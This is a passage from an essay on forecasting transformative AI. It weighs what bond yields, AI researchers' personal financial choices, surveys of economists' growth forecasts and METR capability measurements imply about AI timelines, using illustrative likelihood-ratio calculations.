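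Researchers at AI companies face the harsher accusation of helping to build something they say may kill everyone. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 percent or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Whether staying makes sense for such a person depends on whether their work raises or lowers the danger. If a safety researcher lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, she saves about 8,000 lives on average. She could do as much harm if her work mainly helps her employer release dangerous models sooner.

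She can also want the whole industry to slow down while thinking that her own resignation would not slow it. These views are consistent, but they also suit someone whose shares are worth millions, so outsiders have reason to be suspicious. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that after Hubinger backed Coxon, many people accused Anthropic of using fear as marketing, weeks before it sold shares to the public. Coxon's resignation is a good answer to that charge in his own case, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate, and Forlini criticised him for offering no specific evidence of what the companies had done wrong.

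A researcher who stays in her job for the money may still believe her own warnings, just as a smoker can believe that cigarettes cause cancer. She may be violating her own standards, but that doesn't mean she is lying about what she expects.

The charge of hypocrisy also applies to some optimists. Price found that some of the people most hopeful about AI feared they had only a few years left to make money. If they expected everyone to share in the abundance, they would have little reason to hurry. Their rush suggests they expect displacement, at least for people who own nothing. However, some might be just as eager to get rich if AI did not exist.

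## How far this evidence should move a forecast

People can sincerely believe a forecast that is wrong. The followers of Harold Camping who chose 5 dollars now over 500 dollars after his predicted end of the world were sincere, but the prediction was false. So anyone who uses other people's savings, careers or investments to forecast AI has to ask both what those people believe and whether they would be less likely to believe it if it were false.

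The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A forecaster who gives a hypothesis a 50 percent chance has odds of 1 to 1, and she multiplies these odds by the ratio to update her forecast. If the evidence is three times as likely when the hypothesis is true, her odds rise to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. If the evidence is equally likely either way, her forecast should not change, however striking the evidence is.

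### What bond yields are worth as evidence

Suppose, using illustrative probabilities, that a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that transformative AI will arrive within 15 years. She then learns that long-term real yields contain no visible AI premium, meaning no extra yield clearly attributable to AI. She thinks that if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, there is a 90 percent chance of seeing no premium. The other 10 percent allows for false alarms, in which investors wrongly expect it soon.

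If transformative AI will arrive within 15 years, a premium appears only if investors notice in time and yields then rise. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.4 that investors notice in time and, if they do, 0.6 that yields rise. The chance of a premium is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, so the chance of seeing none is 0.76. If the chance of seeing none is 0.9 when transformative AI won't arrive within 15 years, the likelihood ratio is 0.76/0.9, or 0.84, and her forecast falls from 50 to about 46 percent. If she instead gives a probability of 0.9 that investors notice and 0.95 that yields then rise, the 0.76 becomes 0.145, and her forecast falls to about 14 percent.

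| Chance that investors notice | Chance that yields then rise | Likelihood ratio | Forecast that started at 10% | Forecast that started at 50% | Forecast that started at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 9% | 46% | 77% |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 7% | 41% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 5% | 34% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 2% | 14% | 39% |

Most of the dispute over interest rates is about the first two columns. The efficient market hypothesis suggests that investors would notice, but limits to arbitrage might keep them from acting on it. Yields might then rise because of the link between expected growth and real rates, though a fear of displacement could keep them down. Both numbers have to be high for yields to change the forecast much. If investors were certain to notice but yields had only an even chance of rising, the forecast would still be 36 percent.

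Investors may be unlikely to notice that transformative AI is coming, even if they are all clever and well informed. Perhaps nobody in 2026 can tell whether it will arrive in 2038 or 2060. The best investors would then hold the same opinion in either case, and a forecaster could learn nothing from that opinion about which date is right. Investors might also have only slight evidence of the date, which would make the premium too small to detect.

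A forecaster who lowers her estimate because she sees no premium must also be willing to raise it if she sees one. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, a visible premium should take her from 50 to 71 percent, and with 0.9 and 0.95 it should take her to 90 percent. Real yields have risen by more than a point since late 2022. A forecaster who would attribute any such rise, however large, to government deficits or inflation would hardly ever recognise an AI premium, so she can't treat its absence as strong evidence that AI is far off.

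### What a researcher's savings add

Suppose an AI researcher says that transformative AI will probably arrive within ten years, and a listener adjusts her forecast according to how good she thinks such people's judgment is. Later she learns that he has stopped saving for retirement. This is good evidence that he is sincere, because he is much more likely to stop saving if he means what he says than if he is repeating his friends' opinions or promoting his employer.

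Suppose a forecaster learns that a man who says he believes in a short AI timeline has stopped saving. If she already took him at his word, she has learned almost nothing new about AI, and her forecast should barely move. His decision depends on his belief, so he is about as likely to stop saving if that belief is wrong as if it is right.

Jacob Coxon's choice to resign and give up his Anthropic shares matters more to a listener who suspected that his warning was marketing. She may have given the warning no weight, and she should now give it as much as any sincere researcher's opinion. But giving up more money can't make a forecast more reliable than its author's judgment.

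The one exception is an employee who has seen an unreleased model. She may be forbidden to describe it, but if she cancels her pension contributions, her choice contains information that her public statements don't. However, an outsider can't distinguish her from a colleague who cancelled his after reading a blog post.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the group's forecasters agreed on 2027. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline among them, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

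The biggest single influence on them was a report from METR, the organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the report had moved many people towards shorter timelines. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

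People who change their minds after reading the same report do not provide independent evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that transformative AI is near, and that METR's findings are twice as likely if it is near as if it is not. The report should raise her estimate to 67 percent. She then hears that five acquaintances have read it and stopped saving. If she doubled her odds again for each of them, she would reach 98 percent without having learned anything else about AI. Their agreement is some evidence if they checked METR's reasoning, but far weaker evidence than five separate investigations.

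The field is small, so such overlaps are common. Kokotajlo's plan to run down his savings and his new forecast both reflect one person's opinion. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2022 timelines supplied the main case in the interest-rate essay, now works at METR, as does Nikola Jurković, who argued for leaving college early.

A forecaster may start with a long timeline because American growth has stayed near 2 or 3 percent for decades. Bond investors know that history too, and it is probably one reason they expect normal growth. If she lengthens her timeline again because yields are low, she partly counts that history twice. Someone who already lengthened her timeline after reading Chow and colleagues in January 2023 should now consider only how yields have changed since then.

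### Expecting capable AI and ordinary growth

Low yields can also coexist with short timelines if investors expect very capable AI to have modest economic effects, as many economists do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Basil Halperin co-wrote both this paper and the interest-rate essay.

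They described three levels of AI capability for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all programming jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The economists on average gave these probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. Every participant also forecast economic growth, both overall and on the assumption that each scenario came true. The table shows the median forecasts of yearly American growth:

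| Group | Late 2020s, overall | Late 2020s, rapid scenario | Late 2040s, overall | Late 2040s, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Forecasters with excellent records | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

No group's median is close to 30 percent. The economists most often explained their answers by pointing to the decades it took electricity, cars and personal computers to raise productivity. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists other reasons, such as the years it takes to build power stations and the possibility that enough people stop working to reduce output. Those who predicted the fastest growth mostly expected AI to make major scientific discoveries before 2030.

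Karger and colleagues then asked why the economists' forecasts for 2030 varied. They pooled everyone's probabilities and divided the total variance into four parts. Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario made up 79 percent, and their uncertainty about which scenario would happen made up another 5 percent. The rest came from disagreement between economists, mostly about how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI capability (16.1 percent) rather than which level AI would reach (0.3 percent).

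That 0.3 percent is small partly because these economists think the pace of AI makes little difference to growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario at least a 20 percent chance, and another quarter gave it less than about 7 percent. Since they expect growth to be only about one point higher in that scenario, a gap of 13 percentage points in its probability changes expected growth by 0.13 points. If they expected rapid progress to bring growth of 30 percent, the same disagreement would change it by almost 4 points.

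The survey has other weaknesses. Only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed it. The website prominently showed past growth figures, which may have drawn forecasts towards them. Two economists could have imagined different machines when they read about the rapid scenario, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may be about AI. But a separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability and made much the same economic forecasts, as one would expect if people mostly treat AI progress and the economy separately.

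If bond investors shared these economists' views, real yields would hardly react to news about AI. If the economists all became certain of the rapid scenario, their median growth forecast for the late 2020s would rise from 2.5 to 3.3 percent. At the rate Chow and colleagues found in data from inflation-linked bonds, that would add about half a percentage point to real yields. Investors could therefore be sure that AI will outperform people at most tasks by 2030 without producing a visible premium.

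Investors could expect human-level AI soon and still accept low yields, but not if they expected transformative AI as defined here. Low yields are therefore better evidence against explosive growth than against human-level AI. Someone who forecasts both should lengthen her timeline for explosive growth but may leave her timeline for human-level AI almost unchanged.

### The 2023 inference almost four years later

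In January 2023, Chow and colleagues wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" the idea of transformative AI within ten years. They answered "Probably!" to their own question of whether readers should change their views because of this.

American economic growth has so far stayed close to the 2.6 percent a year that the essay's fitted line implied. According to Karger and colleagues, it was 2.39 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, though two of those years came before the essay.

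This test is easy to pass, because anyone who expected the economy to carry on as usual would have made nearly the same prediction. Even someone who saw a 50 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years, with the same risk every year, would have put the chance of it not arriving by December 2026 at 76 percent. For someone who saw a 50 percent chance within five years, the figure is 58 percent. If a reader in 2023 gave equal probability to the ten-year timeline and to the view that transformative AI was certainly decades away, the uneventful years since then should have lowered her probability for the ten-year timeline only from 50 to 43 percent.

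AI has changed far more than the economy has. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and estimates that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. METR's tasks are not freelance jobs, but on this measure AI already seems to have passed the programming part of the slow scenario that economists gave a 39 percent chance of describing 2030.

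The same tests also help explain why growth has not followed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Everyday work is often closer to these tasks than to a programming problem with a checkable answer.

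In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares projections from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the projected lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take about a year and a half at the pace METR measured. The gap would take longer to close if Naam is right that performance on real work is improving more slowly.

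Anyone who took the 2023 essay to mean that AI would not become much more capable within a few years was badly misled. The essay did not claim this, but its readers were debating when AI would reach human level, and many would have assumed that a warning about "AI timelines" applied to that question too. The claim about growth has held up so far, with six years left to run. AI's progress since 2023 has made that claim more likely to fail, and the rise in real yields should also count slightly against it, though the rise has many possible causes.

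### Whether traders or researchers know more

Some of the most relevant information about AI is not public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The efficient market hypothesis, in the form Chow and colleagues use, covers only public information, so a bond price could be perfectly efficient and still not reflect these details.

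Traders learned METR's main conclusion, which was free to read from November 5, 2026, but they could not check it. Even the people who saw the unredacted material were not certain. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

Specialists' recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its past rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They cannot say with confidence why the model was wrong.

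In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated 12 hours for a model released only two and a half months after the previous leader, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR reported 27 hours in November. That figure comes from a different set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but her January guess now looks better than it did in March.

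If people who study AI full-time have been surprised by how fast it has advanced, bond traders probably have been too. This is a good reason to prefer researchers' forecasts of AI's abilities, but a much weaker reason to prefer their forecasts of economic growth, because being right about software tasks does not show that someone understands how quickly hospitals or building firms will change. Bond traders have spent their careers judging growth, inflation and government debt, though none of them has seen growth of 30 percent a year.

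A forecast of transformative AI requires knowledge of both AI and economics, and few people have both. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the differences between AI experts and economists were smaller than the differences within each group. But the sample included only 27 people from AI companies and may have missed those with the shortest timelines.

### The case for starting from market prices

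Chow and colleagues called their argument the "best existing outside view evidence" on AI timelines. An *outside view* predicts an event from a general guide, such as how often similar things have happened, while an *inside view* works through the details of the case. Nothing quite like transformative AI has happened before, so forecasters have no good set of similar events to count. The inside view also seems unreliable, since one detailed model gave a 4 percent chance to something its makers think happened three months later.

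A bond price avoids both problems. It combines the judgments of very many people who lose money if they are wrong and who can use METR's reports, economists' surveys and anything else they find convincing. They also became bond investors for reasons unrelated to their views on AI. Many AI researchers, by contrast, chose their field because they already expected AI to be important, so it is not very surprising that most of them expect this, whether or not they are right.

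The growth survey strengthens this case. Unlike a bond price, a growth forecast does not depend on how much people will value an extra dollar in the future, and both methods suggest that explosive growth is unlikely soon. The two are not fully independent, since investors read economists. But someone who expects growth of 30 percent within ten years disagrees with bond investors, economists, forecasters with excellent records and most of the AI experts in the survey, and should be able to explain what they have all missed.

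### The case for ignoring market prices

She might answer that the bond market would look the same whether she was right or wrong. In the worked example, this is true if investors have a 0.2 chance of noticing and yields then have a 0.5 chance of rising. The product, 0.1, equals the chance of a false alarm, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and yields should not affect her forecast. She can reasonably choose numbers that low if she expects AI to kill everyone with little warning, or to make most savers afraid of poverty.

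It is also unclear which way yields should move. The blog Marginal Revolution published the 2025 abstract of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* with a one-word answer to the title's question, "No". By 2026, Andrews and Farboodi had interpreted similar falls in yields around AI releases as a sign that investors do take transformative AI seriously. If economists can read the same fall in yields as evidence of either belief or disbelief, its likelihood ratio must be close to 1.

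Market prices also add less to a forecast than they did in 2023, when forecasters had few direct measurements of how long a task AI could complete or how much it sped up research. Forecasters now have both, and bond investors can see little that they can't. A forecaster who has already studied these measurements can learn from yields only what investors think AI will do to growth and survival, and how good they are at judging it.

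Even so, ignoring prices completely is hard to justify if she predicts several years of explosive growth that bondholders will share. For that scenario, a product of 0.1 means investors would be no more likely to demand higher yields when such growth was coming than when it was not. Investors had some warning of earlier booms, and asset managers now publish research on AI and interest rates. If she raised the two probabilities only to 0.5 and 0.7, a forecast of 50 percent would fall to 42 percent.
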